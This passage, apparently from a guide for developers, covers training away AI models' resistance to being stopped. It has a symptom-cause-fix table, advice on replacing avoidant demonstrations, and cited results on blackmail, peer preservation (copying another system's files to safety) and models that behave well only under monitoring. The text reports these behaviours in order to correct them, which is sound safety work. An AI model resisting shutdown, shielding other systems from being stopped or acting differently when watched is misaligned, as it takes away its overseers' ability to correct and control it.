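| Prefers places where nobody can stop it | High-scoring attempts in which a stop became less likely | Cancel the reward those attempts gained, and penalise unseen faults equally |
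| Repeats a harmful action when the gain is large | Corrective stops labelled self-protective | Correct the labels and add a lasting block |
| Protects other systems from being stopped | Rules about harm with no mention of machines | Add examples of carrying out such a shutdown |

The developer should also run the tests on the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If that earlier model already avoided being stopped, changing the reward may not be enough, and the developer should also examine the demonstrations or the teacher model. Engels and Nanda found that deleting bad examples often works surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed blackmail behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. A developer should therefore replace a transcript that shows avoidance with a good answer to the same request.

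Adding examples of good conduct can help too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained open models with reinforcement learning on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, improved on unfamiliar subjects and on general alignment tests. Results for other models were much weaker. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

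After any change, the developer needs to test the model on new scenarios. A model trained on the failed test may have learned only what that test rewards, and a grader-following model would learn exactly that. The new scenarios should also cover other ways of avoiding a stop, because one kind of interference can fall while another rises. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rate at which it copied another system's files to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, which a developer testing only for copied files would have reported as a two-thirds improvement. But the rate at which it behaved well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the combined rate of all kinds of interference hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points.
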